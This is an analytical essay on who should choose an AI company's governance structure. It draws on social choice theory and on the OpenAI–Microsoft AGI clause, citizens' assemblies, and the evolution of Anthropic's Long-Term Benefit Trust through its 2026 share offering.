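An organization can abandon its purpose without changing the wording. Tirole notes that governments give their departments very loose goals, such as "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States" for the State Department, with almost no instructions for particular situations. A mission to benefit all of humanity is at least as loose. Marlstone's directors could release a model early because the money would pay for safety research, or hold it back because it might be dangerous, and cite the same sentence in the charter either way.

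Founders can reduce this discretion by tying control to events that a court can check. Hart describes research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital contracts, in which investors may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give up most of their control if the company does very well. Marlstone could keep its limits on investors until, say, three other companies each had a quarter of its revenue. Nobody would then need to trust the fund's opinion about whether the period of many rivals had begun. But the founders would have to guess today how to measure that change, and revenue might be a poor measure if the most dangerous rival sold nothing.

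In Hart's later work, which VoxEU summarizes, rigid contracts force people into bad decisions when circumstances change. Flexible contracts can be adapted, but they leave room for people to feel cheated and put in less effort. This is a reason for Marlstone to make some clauses harder to change than others. Paying the safety panel several years ahead would probably help whether the company dominates or has many rivals, so the founders lose little by making that clause very hard to change. The profit cap helps in one of those futures and hurts in the other, so somebody should be able to lift it, preferably somebody who won't get richer by doing so.

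## Whether any neutral authority could choose the structure

People who wouldn't profit from lifting Marlstone's profit cap can still disagree about lifting it. To isolate the effect of disagreement, suppose the perfect expert does exist and has told everyone exactly what each structure would lead to, so nobody disputes the facts. Could anyone then rank the structures for humanity?

Suppose humanity consists of three groups of equal size, choosing among nonprofit control (N), a purpose trust (T) and an ordinary company (O).

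| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | N | T | O |
| Compromisers | T | O | N |
| Builders | O | N | T |

The cautious group wants investors to have as little power as possible. The compromisers like the trust and think a charity would leave the company short of money. The builders want an ordinary company, but if somebody has to restrain it, they would rather have a charity supervised by an attorney general than trustees who answer to hardly anyone.

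If the three groups vote on two options at a time, N beats T because the cautious group and the builders prefer it. T beats O because the cautious group and the compromisers prefer it. O beats N because the compromisers and the builders prefer it. Each option loses to another by two to one, so majority voting can't identify a best one.

Whoever chairs the meeting can get any of the three structures chosen, without bribing or misleading anyone, by setting the order of the votes. If the groups first vote between nonprofit control and the trust, and then between the winner and the ordinary company, the ordinary company wins. If they start with the trust and the ordinary company, nonprofit control wins. If they start with the ordinary company and nonprofit control, the trust wins.

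Majority voting is only one way to turn many rankings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better, and set some conditions for it to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains them, and each looks modest:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any coherent rankings that people may have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
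- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the result's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, as the example of the three groups shows. If the groups instead give two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a last, the three options tie. A tie counts as a ranking, but scoring by points fails the last condition. Suppose three people rank the options N-T-O and two rank them T-O-N. T beats N by 7 points to 6. If the two then decide that O is worse than N, their ranking becomes T-N-O and N beats T by 8 to 7, although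 nobody has changed their mind about whether N is better than T.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow wanted a rule that would work for every possible set of rankings, but real groups may never produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting gives a ranking without cycles when the options fit on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favorite point. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in the classic voting cycle don't fit on any such line. With three options on a line, nobody would rank the middle one last, but N, T and O are each somebody's last choice. If the builders cared only about how much power investors have, the options would fall on a line in the order O, T, N, and the trust would beat both of the others.

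Arrow's rules also use only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. The cautious group may see an ordinary company as a catastrophe, while the builders merely find trustees annoying. Counting the strength of these preferences could break the cycle, but somebody would have to decide how to weigh annoyance against catastrophe, which is the same problem as deciding how much weight to give the public relative to shareholders.

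An outside authority could avoid all this by imposing its own ranking. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the imposed ranking would stand even if everyone preferred another, which violates the weak Pareto condition. The theorem limits only what can be worked out from people's rankings, so a best structure may still exist, and some people may be right about which it is.

In *Reason and Justice*, a revised version of a 2016 lecture, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a "maximal" option, one that is not worse than any other available. He rejects the demand for a best option, one at least as good as every other. The two differ when some options can't be compared.

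Suppose Marlstone's lawyers add a fourth structure, D, in which management can dissolve the safety panel at any time, and all three groups rank it last. If one structure counts as worse than another only when all three groups agree, then D is worse than N, T and O. The groups disagree about every pair of those three, so none of them is worse than another. Each is therefore maximal, but none is best. Marlstone could defend choosing any structure except D.

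Partial agreement can sometimes settle more than this. In the earlier comparison, Petra's version of Marlstone scored 3 points more for shareholders, and the trust scored 2 points more for the public. The trust scores higher overall whenever the public counts more than one and a half times as much as shareholders. People who would count the public twice, five times or ten times as much can all choose the trust without agreeing on the exact weight.

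According to La Vie des idées, Sen sees no reason why judging X better than Y should require a best option, Z. The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real* gives Sen's example that people can compare a Dalí with a Picasso without deciding whether the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world. It also observes that a society that rejects slavery is more just than one that endorses it, whatever a perfectly just society would be like.

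Some philosophers reply that even a comparison needs criteria, and that working out and ordering those criteria would also identify the best option. This seems right about close calls. The cautious group and the builders rank the trust differently because they use different criteria, and Sen's method won't resolve that disagreement. But people with very different criteria can still agree to reject D, so a neutral authority could at least give the founders a short list.

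### An adviser nobody can consult

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth described a neutral authority that would be hard to improve on. Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone would be affected, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. On Firth's account, calling an act right means, roughly, that any such observer would approve of it.

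Firth used the ideal observer to explain what moral statements mean, and his explanation doesn't require one to exist. Marlstone's founders can't ask one for advice. They can only imagine what one would say, and they will probably imagine someone who shares their views. Petra, for example, may imagine an observer who favors ten-vote shares. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, asked whether two observers with all the right qualities might still react differently to the same facts. If they might, one could agree with the cautious group and the other with the builders.

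Even a real ideal observer would not automatically be entitled to choose. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know what should be done may therefore rule. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but this doesn't give the doctor the right to control the patient's diet. Estlund thinks a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them. People can agree that some know better than others and still reasonably disagree about who those people are.

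Estlund was writing about political authority, which most companies don't have. A bakery's owners can choose an ordinary corporation without anyone's permission, because their employees and investors agreed to join and their neighbors can ignore them. Estlund's argument applies to Marlstone only to the extent that its decisions, like laws, affect outsiders who can't opt out. AI companies invite the comparison by saying they are acting for all of humanity. Barkett argues that their authority over the future comes from technical capacity and capital rather than from a democratic mandate like a state's. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which alone writes the principles that govern its models' behavior and so in effect asks everyone else to trust it with political choices.

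If knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to choose Marlstone's structure, somebody has to appoint the person who will. The fund proposes a retired judge and Petra proposes an engineer. The shareholders could decide, but a vote by shares favors the fund, which holds 45, and a vote by head favors the employees. A committee could pick the voting rule, but they would then need a way to pick the committee.

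This regress has no logical end. In practice, it stops when people reach an authority, such as a court or an elected official, that they already accept for some other reason. None of these authorities is very well suited to choosing a company's governance structure, because they exist to do other jobs.

### Courts, officials and governments

Judges are probably the most impartial candidates. A judge in a case involving Marlstone would own none of its shares and would not be chosen by either side. But courts answer the questions that plaintiffs bring them, and a plaintiff would ask whether Marlstone's directors broke the law. N, T and O would presumably all pass Delaware's lenient test for directors' decisions. The court would roughly follow Sen's recommendation, rejecting the indefensible options and leaving the company to choose among the rest.

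State attorneys general can demand more from a charity, but they work for one state. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that in return for not opposing OpenAI's recapitalization, his office had secured safety, the proper use of charitable assets, and a commitment that the company would remain in California. Californians elected him partly to look after their economy, but OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and someone in Nairobi has little reason to care where the company keeps its offices.

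National governments have a wider mandate, though it ends at their borders, and they can hire experts and force companies to hand over information. But they are less neutral than courts because they want to use the technology. In October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft that let OpenAI serve American national security customers on any company's cloud (OpenAI, 2025). A government that depends on Marlstone's models for its defense has a stake in who controls Marlstone.

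Governments may also know too little. According to *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), technology companies make some of the most important decisions about AI without the accountability or transparency expected of governments. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore describes a forecast of Europe's future in which regulators aren't allowed to use the tools they are supposed to regulate. Landemore thinks no government currently moves fast enough on AI, or has the will or standing to act on it alone.

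An expert panel could have the knowledge that judges and officials lack, but its impartiality and mandate would depend on who appointed it. OpenAI and Microsoft have tried appointing such a panel for a question worth billions of dollars.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Somebody therefore had to decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

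At first, OpenAI's own board was to decide when AGI had been attained. A lawyer quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* thought it would often be unusual for a board to make such a decision, but noted that this board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission. The board could at least find out what the models were able to do, but it was not neutral, because OpenAI was a party to the contract.

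The companies then tried a more measurable test. According to a December 2024 report that Willison quotes, their 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could help apply that test, but it doesn't measure whether a system outperforms people at most work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. A system that met the charter's standard would fail the profit test if it earned little, and a less capable one might pass if it sold extremely well.

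Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

| | Once AGI arrived | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | The agreement ends | The agreement continues |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | End | Last through 2030 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive sale of API access through its Azure cloud | End | Continue |
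| Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products | Last through 2032 | Last through 2032 |

The last row shows how much the clause had already weakened. Even if the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would now keep its access to the models through 2032, including models that came afterward. The verdict still mattered a great deal, because OpenAI stood to gain from a yes and Microsoft from a no. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict but didn't remove it. For every $100 that OpenAI no longer had to pay, Microsoft would lose $100 and its stake would gain about $27 at most.

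OpenAI also controlled whether the panel had anything to review, because the experts could reject a declaration but couldn't make one. OpenAI could therefore wait to make a declaration until the evidence looked good or the payments became burdensome.

The panel's neutrality was hard to judge from outside. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the two companies would appoint the experts themselves and had not named them, disclosed their criteria or defined AGI. The companies' leaders also seemed to think little of the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone for one's own company as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

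Two companies with opposite interests can often agree on a fair arbitrator, and commercial arbitration depends on this. Such a panel, whose authority came only from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, might well have been fair to both companies. But the public also had a stake, because OpenAI's mission concerns who benefits from AGI, and nobody represented the public in choosing the experts.

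In February 2026 a joint statement posted by Microsoft said that the terms announced in October had not changed, but the companies changed them two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to the models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison concludes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports, that the clause is gone. The panel had been part of the agreement for six months and apparently never ruled on anything.

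According to The Decoder, the companies made the new deal because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. The deal replaced the experts' judgment with dates and a dollar limit, which a court can check far more easily than whether AGI has arrived.

They could do this because nobody else had signed the agreement. An authority that chose Marlstone's structure would be just as easy to remove unless it could veto changes to its own role. With that veto it would be quite powerful, and the founders would again have to ask who should appoint it. Its task would also be much harder than the panel's, which was to answer one yes-or-no question.

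### Drawing lots for control

People who can't agree on a structure can sometimes agree on a fair procedure for choosing one. This is the main alternative to looking for a neutral authority, and it is less demanding. The procedure has to give those affected a say and prevent anyone from rigging the outcome, but it doesn't have to find the best structure for humanity.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, suggest one way to build this into a company. A perpetual purpose trust would hold a "golden share", a nominal share that can outvote all the others combined. A committee would govern the trust. Its members would be a representative sample of the public, drawn by lot, or stakeholders could elect them. Seger and colleagues give the idea one sentence in a long paper about whether companies should publish their models, and they don't work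 out the details.

At Marlstone, the committee could fire Petra by electing five directors who want her gone. The fund's 45 votes couldn't prevent this, and neither could Petra's 300 if she had ten-vote shares. The legal arrangement has a precedent. Anthropic's co-founders already hold a single share that outvotes the rest on most matters, though the proposal would give such a share to strangers.

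The lottery might work something like the sample plan for a citizens' assembly in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024). The organizers would draw 100 people who roughly match the British population in geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. They would meet for 60 hours, over six full days and four evenings, to hear from experts and discuss the risks of AI persuasion. A committee of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That would suit a mission to benefit all of humanity, but an American AI company seems unlikely to propose it, and the American government seems unlikely to allow it.

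Seger and colleagues also describe milder versions. People drawn by lot could elect an oversight board from a list of nominees, perhaps chosen by public officials such as state governors. Or two or three members of the board could commit to voting as a public poll or a citizens' assembly decides. At Marlstone, two such members would be a minority of the board, but three would be a majority.

A lottery stops the regress at one important point, the choice of individual members, because the fund can't arrange for a friend to be drawn. Somebody still has to decide whom to draw from, which traits the sample should match, what question to put to the members and which experts should brief them. Those decisions could determine the result, just as the chair in the voting example determined it by choosing only the order of the votes.

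Fairness isn't enough either. If it were, Marlstone could choose among N, T and O by rolling a die, which would give each the same chance. Estlund makes this point about democracy with the example of a coin toss. People also expect a procedure to have some tendency to get things right, which is why supporters of such assemblies want the members to study before they decide. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes giving members access to experts and stakeholders, and argues that a representative sample gives the result democratic legitimacy.

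In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that a group resembling the public can tell a company what the public might think, but that the public hasn't authorized it to decide anything. Its members don't report back, and the group has usually disbanded before anyone can complain. Farrell adds that AI companies like to hand over questions that annoy them, such as how a model should talk about public figures, but keep the ones that affect their profits, including who decides on new releases and who gets the money.

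The companies' record so far supports Farrell. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's program, reports that it funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input, but never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Anthropic and a partner organization collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, but a small internal team, with some outside advice, wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026. None of these exercises gave the public control over a release or a board of directors.

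A golden share would give it both. It would also make Farrell's complaint about accountability more serious, since 100 unelected people would control Marlstone outright and nobody could vote them out. Juries are unelected too, but a jury disbands after one case. Short terms and a duty to publish reasons would help, though members with short terms would know less about the company than Petra does.

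Landemore proposes a much larger process. Because citizens' assemblies around the world might need years, AI companies would first consult hundreds of millions of people through their own chatbots and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. Live online discussions and then assemblies could revise it later. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women's participation, and later generations corrected them. The finished document would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Marlstone's directors might learn from it what the public wants from AI, but it wouldn't determine who the directors are.

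### Trade-offs that nobody can show the members

A citizens' assembly works best when its members can find out what each choice would make them give up. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* gives typical questions, such as whether to keep building nuclear power plants. People who have never thought about nuclear power can learn what a plant costs, how often plants have failed and what the alternatives are, and then argue about what matters most.

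Marlstone's committee would find it harder to choose between ordinary shares and strict limits on investors. In the two-futures example, the better structure depended on how likely one dominant project was, so two experts with different forecasts could lead the committee to opposite choices. Even if the members agreed entirely about values, they could be left to decide by which expert sounded more convincing, and whoever picked the experts might in effect have picked the structure.

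Supporters of public deliberation can answer that this gives the committee the wrong job. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can say what is possible, while the public says what is desirable. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* adds that an assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and later to reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately. An assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand.

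Marlstone's committee might therefore rule that no release may carry more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. Somebody would still have to estimate whether the next model's chance is one in ten thousand or one in fifty. If the only estimate comes from engineers who work for Petra, she regains much of the power that the golden share took from her. The committee would therefore need its own technical staff.

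The committee could make some decisions about Marlstone's structure without relying much on forecasts, such as who may lift the profit cap, how long that person serves, what reasons they must publish and who can remove them. Towns, unions and clubs have argued about similar rules for centuries, and a hundred strangers could learn a good deal about the trade-offs in 60 hours.

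## The view that a structure should start as an experiment and be revised

Marlstone's founders could also choose a structure that looks reasonable, write down who may change it, and correct it as they find out what goes wrong. On this view, nobody has to foresee the best structure, because a company that notices and fixes its mistakes should end up with a better one than it started with.

The clearest example is Anthropic, which called the design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust "a considered hypothesis" when it announced the trust in 2023, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

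Anthropic said it started this way partly because it thought people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It also suspected that a young company works best when few people have to agree, and that checks on its leaders matter more as its effects on society grow. So the trust would get its power in stages, and the company could correct the design before much depended on it. But any rule that lets well-meaning people repair the trust may also let other people dismantle it.

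### The trust as Anthropic first designed it

The lawyers started with a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public's interests but answer only to stockholders. They added a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. A Delaware trust institution has a narrow administrative role, which keeps the trust under Delaware law, but five trustees make the trust's decisions. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Ordinary directors often receive shares, so they lose money if a safety delay lowers the share price.

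Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. After that, the trustees would elect their own successors for one-year terms. They would consult the company's directors and chief executive, but the company could not veto their choices. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new directors, and they wanted the short terms to make the trustees judge one another often.

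The trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only the trust holds. These shares let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors to give them a director "into the future".

Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps, and the trustees can ask for any information reasonably relevant to the trust's purpose. It may refuse a request if, for example, the material is confidential to a customer or would cost far more to produce than it is worth.

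The rules for changing the trust matter most to the experimental view. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trustees had the power to elect most of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on a change. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees, which the lawyers called a failsafe. The required supermajority would grow over time, on the theory that the company would have less to learn and more at stake.

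At Marlstone, a threshold of 65 votes would let the fund and the employees abolish the trust together. Once it rose to 80, they would also need some of Petra's votes. A clause that looks like a small adjustment in the charter therefore determines whether Petra can stop the others from abolishing the trust.

It is doubtful that a company can learn enough in the early years. Anthropic built the trust for extreme events, such as pressure to release a model that might cause a catastrophe, and did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. If such an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year, a three-year trial has a 27% chance of including at least one. The company would learn whether trustees respond to messages and fill vacancies on time, which is useful, but it might well reach the highest threshold without having seen the trust handle an extreme event.

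### The structure since the share offering

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026) and closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The offering documents set out five classes of shares.

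| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
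| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' 50.1% shouldn't be added to the trust's board majority, because they belong to different votes. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' share normally decides who gets the other three, so together they can choose every director.

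The founders need the special share because they don't own much of the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 10% of all the shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The company can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the 50.1%.

Four people serve as trustees, and the fifth seat is empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five who remains. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research center on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems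 act as people intend. He is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Anthropic created Class E for the offering. It gives employees votes on specified protections in the structure, but no money. These votes matter because, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now together overrule the company's trustees. In 2023 Anthropic described this power as belonging to a supermajority of stockholders, who then included outside investors.

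Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is the company's president, one of its seven founders, and the chief executive's sister.

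### Four disputes under these rules

Suppose every public shareholder votes for a proposal that the founders oppose, such as an independent review of the company's spending on chips. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote, which is enough to defeat it. The founders also hold at least a tenth of the Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9%, so the proposal would lose by about 55% to 45% or more. Buying more shares wouldn't help the public shareholders, and neither would persuading Amazon, because its Class N shares have no vote. They could still sue the directors or sell their shares.

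The same vote would not affect the trust's four directors. If they wanted a review, they could order one themselves, and the founders' 50.1% couldn't stop them. Public shareholders who want something from Anthropic would therefore do better to convince these directors than to collect votes.

The public has its best chance of deciding a vote when the founders deadlock. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, that share is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders back a board candidate by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way, and the candidate wins by 60% to 40% overall.

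Seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie, so a deadlock requires an abstention, a choice among more than two options, or a departure. Once one founder has left, the other six can split evenly. The side that expects the public to agree then has no reason to compromise, since it wins by holding out. Each founder can still cast Class A votes, though seven stakes of 240 million shares are small compared with everyone else's.

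If the trustees want a new chief executive, they can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, because the offering documents give them no authority over management or strategy. They would have to ask the four directors they elect to do it. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three. If one refuses, the trustees can remove that director and appoint someone more willing.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees may not be able to fill them all by themselves. One empty seat would be enough for Amodei to keep his job. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, explains that the trust had only three directors on the board in early October, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. With six directors, a vote to remove Amodei could tie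 three to three. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on his own job, but a tied motion fails even without his tie-breaking vote.

Even if Amodei were dismissed, he would keep a good deal of influence, and the new chief executive would know this from the first day. He would still be one of the seven people who control the founders' share, and they could keep him on the board. If the employees also took his side, they and the founders could overrule the trust.

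The last case is the founders' departure. Their share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders then get the whole general vote and elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The trust keeps its four directors, since its share has no expiry date, and becomes the most powerful body in the structure.

The public could not fully use its new votes immediately. The board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so replacing all three directors could take several annual meetings. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors of such a board only for cause. The two remaining founders would be ordinary shareholders. If both had given away 80% of their shares by then, they would together own about 0.6% of the company.

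Any five founders can bring this about by leaving, whatever the other two want, which gives them some leverage over Amodei that the trustees lack. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that each founder may also name successors in a confidential, ranked list. If the rule counts only the original founders, as Lichtenberg describes it, successors can't preserve the share by themselves. If Anthropic amended the rule to count successors too, founder control could outlast the founders and pass to people whose names the public doesn't know.

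### Critics of the trust, and the case for an override

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on AI Lab Watch, raised the main objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic kept pointing to the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety ahead of profit. But stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had not shown that the trust "would be able to actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

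Stein-Perlman then got the company's charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter contained a voting threshold for changes to the trust. Stein-Perlman thought it was slightly good news that the charter had nothing worse in it, but the original concerns remained. Two years later, loops found no clause in the current charter that let shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent. This suggested that the override was in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret.

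Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its offering documents in October 2026, three years after announcing the trust. The filing dealt with the complaint about secrecy and let readers see who can enforce the agreement. The company, the trustees and the holder of the founders' share can each enforce it. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit.

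Even if only half of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares counted, 10% would be 850 million shares, worth about $82 billion at the first day's closing price. A few giant investment firms might reach that threshold together. A member of the public who thinks the trustees are neglecting humanity has no way to enforce the agreement.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, worries about the founders more than the stockholders. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they like, and the trust will take over only when enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds partly support this. They know a lot about public health, central banking, national security and physics, but none of them made a career in AI alignment, as Christiano did. They could still choose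 directors who listen to alignment researchers, and Bernanke has more experience than most of those researchers in making unpopular decisions in a crisis.

Mowshowitz's complaint differs from Stein-Perlman's, and the 2026 structure affects them differently. Stein-Perlman feared that investors could get rid of a trust that cost them money. That danger seems smaller now, because Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares and public shareholders can't win a general vote. The people who work at the company now have the power to overrule the trustees. They know more about its models than an investment fund does, but the trust is supposed to oversee them.

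The case for overrides is that the trustees may be wrong. They choose their own successors, and nobody outside the trust can vote them out. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If their character proves poor and no override exists, the company is stuck with them.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, used Ben & Jerry's to make this point to Fortune (2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Fried said the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much they damaged Unilever, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed nobody would copy it, but Fortune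 finds the same fault in OpenAI's nonprofit board before 2025. By this argument, Anthropic's trust is a better design because other people can overrule the trustees.

These examples are good evidence that guardians can cost a company's owners money, but weaker evidence that the guardians were wrong, since a board that is right to protect a mission will sometimes lose its owners money by doing so. A selloff by pension funds measures that cost but is little help in judging whether the mission was worth it.

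The value of an override also depends on the judgment of the people who use it. Suppose Marlstone's trustees block ten releases, eight of them rightly. If Petra and her employees override all ten because each block costs them money, they correct two mistakes and cause eight accidents. If the trustees were right only twice, the same overrides would correct eight mistakes and cause two accidents. Founders who expect to choose sensible trustees should therefore want overrides to be rare, and should give the power to override to people who gain little from the release.

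Anthropic's founders and employees gain from releases. At the first day's closing price, each founder's shares were worth about $23 billion, and more than $4.5 billion would remain after the promised donations, so the pledges reduce the temptation but don't remove it. Requiring both groups to agree is probably safer than letting either act alone, because the founders would have to persuade colleagues who have tested the models. But it provides much less protection when the whole company wants something that the trustees don't, which may be when the trust matters most.

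### Learning or a shift of power

The 2026 structure could reflect lessons from the experiment, or it could mean that the people running it took more control. The changes went in several directions. The trust got its majority, as Anthropic had promised, and it also gained a veto in one situation. Under the company's current safety policy, the chief executive and another officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But Sharma explains that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risks other developers already create. An earlier version of the policy only required executives to tell the trust about a decision to deploy a model.

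Before the offering, two of the three seats outside the trust's control belonged to the common shareholders, who had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The third belonged to the preferred shareholders, mainly investors, for whom Anthropic had created this kind of seat in 2023. Now the founders' share decides all three. The founders gained the most. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

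One reasonable explanation involves learning. A company that sells shares to the public faces a danger that a private one doesn't, because anybody can buy them. Without the special share, the founders' stake would have been too small to stop a hostile group from winning the three remaining seats and using shareholder votes to pressure the other four directors. The Information's sources said the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from such pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic also asked its shareholders to approve the plan. The people giving up power therefore had a say in it.

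But Anthropic could have kept hostile buyers out by giving the 50.1% to the trust. That would have protected the mission from shareholders just as well and left the founders with the votes their own shares carry. It might have given four or five trustees too much power, but it would have better fitted Anthropic's 2023 prediction that a maturing company would need more checks on the people running it. The founders' share removes one of those checks. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but Anthropic could have made that judgment about these seven people equally well in 2023, so it isn't a finding from three years of operating the trust.

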